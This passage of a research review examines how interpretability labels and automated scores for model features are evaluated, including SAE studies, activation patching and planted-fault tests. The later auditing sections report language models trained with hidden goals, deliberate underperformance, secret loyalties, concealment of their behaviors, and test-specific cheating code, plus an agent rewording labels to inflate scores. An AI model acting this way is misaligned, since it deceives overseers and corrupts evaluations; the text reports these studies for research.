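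Seeing the result of an intervention can also help with predicting activity. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied image features that are active on nearly identical photographs but stand for different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. They weakened or strengthened a feature and turned the altered activity back into an image to show what had changed. A language model then predicted which of two similar photographs would activate the feature more. On one set of bird photographs, it was right 62.8 percent of the time with a written label, 73.0 percent with examples of strong and weak activity, and 74.8 percent when the altered images were added to the examples. Adding the images helped in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than two points. The study did not test people, so an ornithologist might gain more or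 less from the images.

### How far activity and effect come apart

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), a Gemma 2 model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked the model's features by how closely their activity was associated with the answers to such questions. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but they also measured the mismatch between features' ranks and the effects of removing them across four models.

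Guo and colleagues tested how often two methods correctly predicted whether removing a feature would make the answer more or less likely, counting only features whose removal had any effect. The first method used how the feature's activity and the model's output varied together across texts, and was right in 17 to 35 percent of cases. The second used the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the feature, and was right in 91 to 97 percent. The first method used only the last word of each text, so it predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier words. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong, so the low figures don't mean that activity usually predicts the wrong direction.

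They also prove that better statistics cannot always show what a model uses a feature for. Two networks can give the same output for every ordinary text but respond differently when an intervention moves their activity in a direction along which it never varies on ordinary texts. Records of activity and output on those texts would be identical for both networks, so no analysis of the records could reveal the difference. An expert who sees only activating texts and the model's answers could not tell the networks apart either.

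The gap between how many features are active and how many have a sizable effect may widen in larger SAEs. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared SAEs with about 16,000 to about a million features on the same layer. From the smallest to the largest, the number of features that were active with some regularity grew 15.6 times, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold grew 4.35 times, from 328 to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2 percent of the smallest SAE's features would pass, so only the growth is informative. Part of the difference may arise because some influential features split into several weaker ones in a larger SAE, each below the threshold. An expert could then read every label correctly and find that no single feature matters much, even though the group does.

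Even a feature that matters may not have one effect that a label could state. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many different texts and recorded how the logits of all possible next words changed each time. They then measured how similar these changes were:

C = the average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of different texts

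Δᵢ is the list of logit changes in text i, and cos is cosine similarity. C is close to 1 if removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. When C was low, Hoang and colleagues looked for other patterns, such as changes that all lie within a few shared directions.

The study covered two groups of features in a small Gemma 2 model. One group helps the model recall which country a city is in. The other is active when the model follows a pattern set by the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, applying an invented rule or translating a word. The table shows how many features had a consistent effect in three types of SAE.

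| Features | Number analyzed | One shared direction | A few shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and country, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| City and country, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| City and country, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |
| Following the prompt, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 (1%) |

The result for the second group makes sense, because a feature that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. In one task, removing nine of these features together reduced the model's accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, whereas removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 percent on average. A label such as "helps to copy an earlier word" could describe these features well, but an expert would need to see the text to predict which word becomes less likely when they are removed.

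The effects may be easier to predict than the table suggests. Suppose removing a feature for France always makes "France" less likely, but makes "Japan" more likely in one text and "Spanish" in another. The measure compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so these effects could count as inconsistent, even though an expert predicting only the change to "France" would be right every time. The study also covers only one layer of one small model and at most 64 texts per feature.

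### When an intervention misleads

Makelov and colleagues argue that even a successful intervention can give a false picture of what a model normally does. Their argument concerns activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one input but replaces part of its activity with the activity from another input. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, the researcher calculates

h′ = h + ((h_other − h) · v) v

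They illustrate the problem with a network of three units that copies its input x to its output. The units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first has no connection to it and the second is connected but always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in activity from an input of 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Because the first unit differs between the two inputs, this patch switches on the second unit. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that this direction carries the input through the network, although the network normally sends nothing along that path.

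Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. The model needs information about which name came first, and they searched one layer for a direction that carries it. They then patched along that direction with activity from a sentence that had the names in the opposite order, which reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. When they kept only the part of the direction connected to the output, the reduction was 13.5 percent. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8 percent. If the model normally used this layer to pass on the order of the names, replacing the whole layer should have reduced the preference too.

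A direction in the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, passed the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model favored the wrong name on average. Patching only the connected part still reduced the preference by 127.5 percent.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that networks often spread information over many units, and that ordinary activity also varies in directions with no connection to the output. A direction that correctly describes how the network represents something can therefore have a large part that is disconnected from the output. They see the effect as a fact about the geometry of representations that a good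 method should be able to discover.

They support this with the three-unit network. Even the third unit, which clearly carries the input, has a disconnected part, because a rise in the third unit can cancel a fall in the second. They calculate that patching only the third unit's connected part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject the one direction that everybody accepts.

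This figure depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length makes the output 5 again. The suspicious direction also gives 5, because the output depends on only one combination of the units. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's doubts about the example but not the reply's calculation. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because describing the same network with different axes would reverse the roles of the two directions. They base their argument on real models, where such a change of axes would have to mix separate parts of the network.

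Wu and colleagues object that the patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and cite their own study, where the figure was about 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of the model contribute to the choice of name, so a part that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

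Both sides expect such directions to be common and disagree mainly about what finding one means. The whole-layer result favors Makelov and colleagues on the narrower question of what GPT-2 normally does, although two signals within the layer could also be canceling each other out. An expert who correctly predicts a patch's effect understands what the patch does. To conclude that the expert also knows how the model uses that direction on ordinary text, a tester would have to repeat the patch with the connected part alone and with the whole layer, and check that the effect remains.

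## Can a language model take the expert's place in the test?

Even the simplest of these tests, activation prediction, takes more time than experts have. The SAE in the medical search engine is small, with 3,072 features. If a clinician judged 20 passages per feature at 30 seconds each, testing all the features would take 512 hours. SAEs for language models often have tens or hundreds of thousands of features. At the same pace, one with 131,000 features would take an expert more than ten years of full-time work.

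Researchers therefore usually give the task to an LLM simulator. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that testing the labels of 100,000 features on 100 texts each would cost about $600 with an open language model. At that price, researchers can test every feature. But the score then depends on how a language model reads the labels, so it applies to experts only if they read the labels in much the same way.

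### From simulation to detection

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure on which most later work builds. The model under study was GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read the texts that most activated one of its neurons and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. It received only the explanation and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual activity:

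r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (p − p̄)²]

Here a is the neuron's activity on a token, p is the prediction, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all texts. A perfect prediction scores 1, and so does one that is always double the actual activity. Neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of texts may contain almost no activity to predict. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, the team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts with the strongest activity.

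Most of the explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those that people wrote. To check whether an explanation could score well by carrying information that only another language model could use, the team asked people to compare explanations, and people preferred those with higher scores. This is reassuring, but these people only rated the explanations and did not use them to make predictions.

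*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to the explanations from *Language models can explain neurons*. It treated each explanation as a claim that a neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or no effect on how GPT-2 XL handled the concept.

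Paulo and colleagues replaced the prediction of exact activity with yes-or-no questions, because an SAE feature is inactive on almost every text. Their software, Delphi, comes from the research group EleutherAI. It first records the SAE's activity on a large collection of texts. For each feature, a language model then reads 40 short texts with the active tokens marked, and writes a label. Finally, a simulator uses the label to judge other texts in one of two ways:

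- In detection, the simulator decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. This is activation prediction, the task that the clinicians and MedGemma did.
- In fuzzing, some of the tokens in each text have marks, and the simulator decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the simulator's accuracy on "yes" items and its accuracy on "no" items, so guessing scores 50 percent. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Random inactive texts rarely show that the first label is too broad, so EleutherAI also tried taking inactive texts from features with similar directions, which are more likely to include near misses.

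### When a more careful label scores lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne (June 2026) compared Delphi's labels with those of interpretability researchers. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature's effect on the output would have explained it better. Two were wrong, and three were hard to read, including one that took 89 words to describe references to time in formal announcements.

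Parkhamchuk and Payne then built a language model agent that could write test sentences, check whether they activated a feature, amplify the feature and revise its label. Interpretability researchers wrote labels with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote the automatic labels and served as the simulator for all three sets of labels. The table shows average scores for 27 features. The embedding score uses a text model to measure whether the label is closer in meaning to texts that activate the feature than to texts that don't.

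| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

On detection and fuzzing, the researchers' labels did only a little better than guessing. One label, "activates on 'so' or 'thus' as part of 'so far' or 'thus far'", which also covered "to" as part of "to date", scored 59 percent on detection. Delphi's label for the same feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent.

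Anyone who applied the longer label correctly would still expect activity on every text with "so far", and would therefore find all the active texts that they would find with Delphi's shorter label. The additional phrases could lower the score only on inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date". If the inactive texts were random, as they usually are in Delphi, very few would contain either phrase. Most of the difference in score must then come from how the simulator applied the longer label, whichever label describes the feature better.

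Two other features are harder to judge. The researchers labeled one as predicting a next word related to applications. This label scored 55 percent on detection, compared with 85.5 percent for Delphi's description of the input. Detection doesn't test a feature's effect on the output, so the score doesn't show whether the researchers were right. The other feature's label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5 percent, though Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate when they tested it by hand. An uninformative label should score about 50 percent, so this one must have led the simulator to the wrong answer on many texts. Either the simulator misunderstood the label or the label was wrong about those texts.

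Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling, because many features are too messy for any short label to describe. They also argue that the researchers' labels were more accurate but harder for the simulator to use. The researchers tried to account for weak activity, which is much noisier than the strongest activity, and the simulator handled the resulting qualifications poorly.

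The second argument fits the "so far" example, but the ceiling does not, because Delphi's label scored almost perfectly there. A ceiling also doesn't explain why the researchers did worse than Delphi on features that are easy to describe. On the five features whose activity was most concentrated on a single token, the researchers' labels averaged 70.0 percent across the three tests and Delphi's averaged 89.5. On the five with the least concentrated activity, the averages were 59.5 and 76.2 percent. Scores were lower for the second group, but the gap between the researchers and Delphi was no larger.

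The researchers' labels may also have been worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them better by five criteria of their own, which the researchers had set out to meet, but they report no blind comparison by independent readers. Researchers can misread features, as *DECODE*'s case study with three researchers showed. But Paulo and colleagues found that a person's labels scored about as well as those of two language models. The embedding scores in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study also differed by less than two points, although such scores are a crude measure and agreed only weakly with people's ratings in Paulo and colleagues' work.

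The "so far" example suggests that the simulator probably causes part of the gap, but one example can't show how much. To find out, people who don't know who wrote each label could use both sets to predict activity on the same texts. If they did better with the researchers' labels, the simulator would be the cause of the gap. A more capable simulator might also handle qualifications better, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller models gave lower scores to the same kind of label.

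Until then, it is risky to let a system revise its labels to raise these scores. In one case, the agent reworded a label 45 times in a row for a gain of 2 percent, without investigating the feature any further. It also rarely amplified features to see their effects, because describing an effect did not raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both Delphi and the agent.

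### High scores without the explanation

A simulator can also score too high, because it may find the right answers without using the explanation. Poché and colleagues studied this with text classifiers, such as ones that predict a person's profession from a short biography. The simulators received explanations of a classifier and predicted its output on new texts, half of which the classifier got wrong.

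Simulators given only the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which is striking because it requires matching many of the classifier's mistakes. Even a simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must match 40 percent of its mistakes to reach 0.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), and one that misses some of the correct answers must match more of the mistakes.

Explanations raised the scores only slightly, and good and bad explanations were hard to tell apart by score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with both methods. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

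One remedy is to replace the class names with codes such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn what each code means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can then raise the simulator's score just by revealing what a code means. Poché and colleagues showed this with a baseline that explained each prediction by naming the class, so that "Class_0" appeared next to the concept "surgeon". The baseline scored higher than every real method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier makes its decisions. Banning class names from explanations would not solve the problem, because a simulator could recognize a surgeon from synonyms or related words.

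Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Use more of the classifier's mistakes. If it is wrong on 80 percent of the test texts, a simulator that always gives the true answer scores only 0.2.
- Include a baseline that leaks the labels, to show how much a method could gain in this way.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance.
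- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot solve from what it already knows.

The last recommendation follows from their finding that explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations. They might also be better at the task without explanations.

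An earlier benchmark avoided this problem by asking questions that have no objectively correct answer. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, wrote yes-or-no questions about topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Each question came from a template with five blanks, and the test filled some blanks with phrases that had not appeared in the examples. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the studied model's answers, with or without explanations, and predicted the probability that the model would answer "yes" to a new one. The main score measures how far the prediction q is from the model's actual probability y:

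KL = y · log(y / q) + (1 − y) · log[(1 − y) / (1 − q)]

None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved GPT-4's predictions. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction of 60 percent when the model's probability is 80 percent scores about 0.09. For one of the two models in the study, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 without explanations and between 0.09 and 0.10 with each kind. For the other, it averaged 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them.

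This could have meant that GPT-4 couldn't use explanations, so Mills and colleagues gave it one they knew was informative. They built a simple artificial model with five variables and described in words which variables mattered most and in which direction. GPT-4's score improved from 0.54 to 0.30, and to 0.16 when it received the exact weights. Ten people then made predictions for part of the benchmark. Overall, explanations did not clearly help them either. On hiring decisions, however, two kinds of explanation helped the people but not GPT-4, which was already more accurate without any. An explanation that doesn't help a language model may therefore still help a person.

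### Clues in the test items

Knowledge of the task helps less when the question is about a single feature, because nobody can guess what feature 206 does. But the way the test is built can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels and scores for SAE features. Most of the active texts were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activity on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that had read the labels.

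Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and depends less on the reconstruction, reached 96.9 percent. Chen found no sign that the language models relied on the position of the marks. In a smaller set of 50 features, the first rule was wrong on 16 items per model, and the models were right on 14 or 15 of those. It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. Either way, a score of 83.8 percent is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label does better.

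The simulation scores from 2023 have a related weakness, because they depend partly on distinguishing the texts with the strongest activity from the random ones. The published data list the five strongest texts for each neuron first, and simply predicting activity on those five gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was not given the order, so it could not use this method. But a simulator could achieve a similar correlation by picking out the texts on the right subject, without identifying which words activate the neuron.

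Shuffled labels are a useful control for both problems. Chen cut texts at random places so that the strongest activity could be anywhere. A commercial decision model then received either the right label for each feature or one that belonged to another feature. Its predictions correlated with the actual activity at 0.331 on average with the right labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, so it clearly used the labels. Chen also recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the labels next to every result. This matters for human tests too, because an expert could notice that the marked word is always in the middle.

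### How well do people and models agree?

Even a simulator that uses the labels may not use them as a person would. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels described texts on which the features were active, but did not ask them to predict anything. Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

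Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, gave people and language models the same task, which used no labels. They argue that a feature can be interpretable even if no short phrase describes it, which may be true of the chess concepts that the grandmasters learned from examples. In their test, which resembles word intrusion, the participant sees five short texts with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the participant has to find the fifth.

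Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model. On average, they found the intruder 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent of the time when the texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activity. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.87, while Claude's correlated with one person's at 0.86 and the other's at 0.69. Each person saw only three to five sets of texts for each of these 40 features, so the last three correlations are rough.

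Language models can therefore identify fairly well the features that have a pattern people recognize. The SAE didn't necessarily discover that pattern, since the medical experts in Wu and colleagues' similar test found the odd token for 44 percent of random directions. The task also doesn't show whether a label would help anyone. Paulo and Belrose compared their intruder scores with the automatic scores for labels and found a correlation of 0.77 for fuzzing but only 0.48 for detection, the test closest to what the clinicians did. Part of the difference may arise because fuzzing and the intruder task both mark tokens, while detection does not.

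Fuzzing agrees best with people in both studies, but its scores are sensitive to how the labels are worded. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested how much scores for the same features change with details of the procedure. When only the wording of the labels changed, stable differences between features accounted for about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores, compared with more than 80 percent for detection. Detection scores still depended heavily on the choice of texts. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one random sample of texts overlapped with the top ten on another sample about as much as chance would predict. Average scores over all features changed much less. If Bouchacourt and Brison chose their 60 best features by an automated score, some may have been selected by luck.

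Agreement looks better when researchers count individual answers than when they compare scores. In *C²R*, three people without special expertise predicted the activity of 30 features. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 97.3 percent of the time, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.74. Many of the texts were probably so easy that everyone agreed, leaving the scores to depend on a few difficult ones. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model used explanations of 25 parts of another model to judge 150 texts. The language model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other, but a sample this small could hide a moderate difference.

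The two annotators in *From Input to Output* were both interpretability researchers. One agreed with an automated score on 38 of the 40 features and the other on 37, but they judged only whether each interpretation was plausible.

### Screening by a model and decisions by experts

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) compared a large language model's judgments with those of three psychologists. The psychologists judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid, discussed their disagreements and accepted 138. The model accepted 286, including 103 of the psychologists' 138. If the model had screened the features first, the psychologists would have had 60 percent fewer to review but would have missed a quarter of the valid ones. If the model had decided alone, almost two thirds of the features it accepted would have been ones the psychologists rejected. In the team's final procedure, a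 psychologist checks the model's labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three.

Automated scores work well for comparing large groups of features and for picking out labels that do no better than shuffled ones. A low score is a reason to recheck a label but not to discard it, because the simulator may have failed to apply a good label. Experts can estimate how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of the rejected features. In the psychologists' case, 35 of the 437 features that the model rejected were valid, so a sample of 50 would have contained about four valid ones.

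Finding out whether experts can use a label still requires testing people. A language model may correctly apply a medical term that a clinician from another specialty does not know, or misapply a qualification that any clinician would understand. Researchers can measure such differences by giving the model and clinicians the same questions. For the medical search engine, this comparison would give a first indication of whether MedGemma's scores can substitute for clinicians' answers on the 2,349 features that no clinician judged.

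## What can be learned from models whose right answer is known?

If clinicians and MedGemma gave the same answers about a feature, both could still be wrong about what it responds to. Nobody knows the true meaning of a feature that formed in ordinary training, so testers can only check an interpretation against more predictions. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular fault, rule or goal. They keep it secret and see whether people find it with the help of an interpretation. AI safety researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

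When researchers train a model to respond to something they chose, they can catch wrong interpretations that still predict the model's behavior well. The radiologist who believed the label "pneumonia" for a feature that responds to portable X-ray machines still predicted its activity fairly well. A researcher who had trained the model to respond to the machines would know that the label was wrong.

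### Finding a planted shortcut

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions of their breeds, and heatmaps for those predictions. They said whether they would recommend selling the model, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model relied on the background of the photographs.

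The heatmaps probably showed the fault. In a related experiment, the team trained a model on images of birds against sky and dogs against a bamboo forest, and its heatmaps clearly highlighted the backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three kinds of heatmap, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. People more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predicted breeds were wrong.

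Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then tested whether it matters if people know what to look for. They trained models to associate one class with a cue, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes:

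reliance = P(model chooses the cue's class after the change | it chose another class before)

A model counted as faulty if its reliance on a cue was above 0.85, and as normal if its reliance on every cue was below 0.10. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, again rated models that recognize dog breeds. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible cues. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a named concept. The table shows the median ratings.

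| What participants saw | Normal model, cues unknown | Faulty model, cues unknown | Normal model, cues known | Faulty model, cues known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective when people did not know about the cues, because a median of 3 is not a rejection. Only people who knew about the cues and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. However, the table shows that even people who did not know about the cues rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one if they saw heatmaps or concept scores, but not if they saw only predictions. The explanations seem to have raised doubts without showing people what was wrong.

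Concept scores are also limited because someone has to think of the concept first. For models that estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray, the team compared the scores for the bones that radiologists examine and found no significant difference between a normal model and one that relied on a hospital tag. Heatmaps had the opposite problem and often highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to score how well any explanation reveals an unknown cue, and concludes that some may work. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the information, but a person may still overlook it.

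SAE features may have an advantage here because an SAE learns them without anyone naming a concept first. A feature for the hospital tag could appear in the list even if nobody suspected the tag, but it would help only if its label were right.

### Recognizing a trigger

In Casper, Li and colleagues' *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), participants only had to recognize the planted fault. The team trained an image classifier to respond to 12 triggers. Four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the model label the image "bullfrog". Another four were changes to the style of the whole image, for instance to the texture of elephant skin. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the model label the image "cicada".

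Nine methods generated or selected images to reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none generally worked for style changes. People who saw all the images did best, but not significantly better than those who saw only the best method's images.

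Two methods used synthetic images of units inside the network. Casper and colleagues chose the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most increased the score of the trigger's class. Images of these units helped people less than images of the class's output unit. So such images may not be enough to reveal a fault in the model, even if they help people predict a unit's activity. This may be because many units together detect a trigger and some of the chosen units respond to other things.

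### Searching for a hidden goal

Investigators of a real model have no list of eight possible faults. In an auditing game, teams examine a language model without knowing what its creators have planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden goal in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model's goal was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams' tools included SAEs and that inspecting active features led teams to the goal.

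This is the clearest evidence that people can use internal features to discover something planted in a language model. But only four teams took part, and they could combine several tools, so the result does not show how much the SAEs contributed. In another game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, teams looked for models that deliberately underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' answers alone were not enough to identify them.

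A team cannot repeat an audit once it has learned the answer. AuditBench therefore replaces people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. The benchmark has 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The creators also trained the models not to confess to these behaviors. After each investigation, the agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

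The most successful tools got unusual text from the model by having it continue a passage outside the chat format, write the user's next message, or finish a reply the investigator had begun. They helped only when another model generated many varied prompts for them.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
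| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Finishing a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Amplifying a direction for honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs made little difference overall, though they helped in some cases. For example, one model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. With SAE features, some of which related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

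An investigator can also have the right label and still miss the answer. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A subject expert who reads a label correctly could miss the answer in the same way.

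### A true reading and a good prediction

People can predict a model's behavior well without finding the planted answer, or find the answer and still predict poorly. The radiologist in the X-ray example predicts well from a false belief. The fork trigger, however, worked on only 30.8 percent of test images, so someone who correctly identified it and predicted "cicada" for every photograph with a fork would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

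A prediction test counts every error, whereas the agent in AuditBench, a planted-answer test, can report nine faults that the model doesn't have and still succeed. Planted-answer tests therefore also need normal models, like those in the dog-breed studies, to measure how often people report a fault that isn't there. Some reports will still be hard to judge, because a model can have real faults that nobody planted.

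*Pando* (2026) combines the two designs. It plants a decision rule, such as when to buy a car, in a language model and gives an AI agent ten of the model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. The score is the agent's accuracy in predicting the model's decisions on new inputs. Because the researchers know the rule, they can also check whether a tool points to the facts the decisions depend on. In a test with experts, researchers could likewise ask them both to predict decisions and to state the rule.

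### Is planted structure easier to find?

The main objection to these tests, which Casper and colleagues raise themselves, is that a planted fault may be unlike any that forms in ordinary training. Planting tends to create an unusually strong link between a trigger and a response, so the trigger may be much easier to find than a real fault.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give a more specific reason. Training on a narrow set of examples often leaves a trace that appears even in unrelated conversations. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for concepts that are active at the start of a reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. But when a behavior forms naturally, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

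One of the team's examples is the function call randomNum(10, 2), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The language model Gemma 3 described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, usually as 2 to 9, according to the team. The input names "max" and "min" had misled the model, and when the team changed them to "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers was wrong.

The team turned many such cases into a counterfactual simulation test, in which an AI agent read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. The agent's predictions did not improve with SAE labels, activation oracles or the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, although each of these tools had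 helped in earlier tests with planted behaviors or belonged to the same family as one that had. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

This supports the objection but does not settle it, because the task changed along with the type of behavior. The agent in an auditing game looks for something hidden, while Karvonen and colleagues' agent was given the suspected cause and could already judge it from the conversation. Some effects of an edit may also be impossible to predict without trying it.

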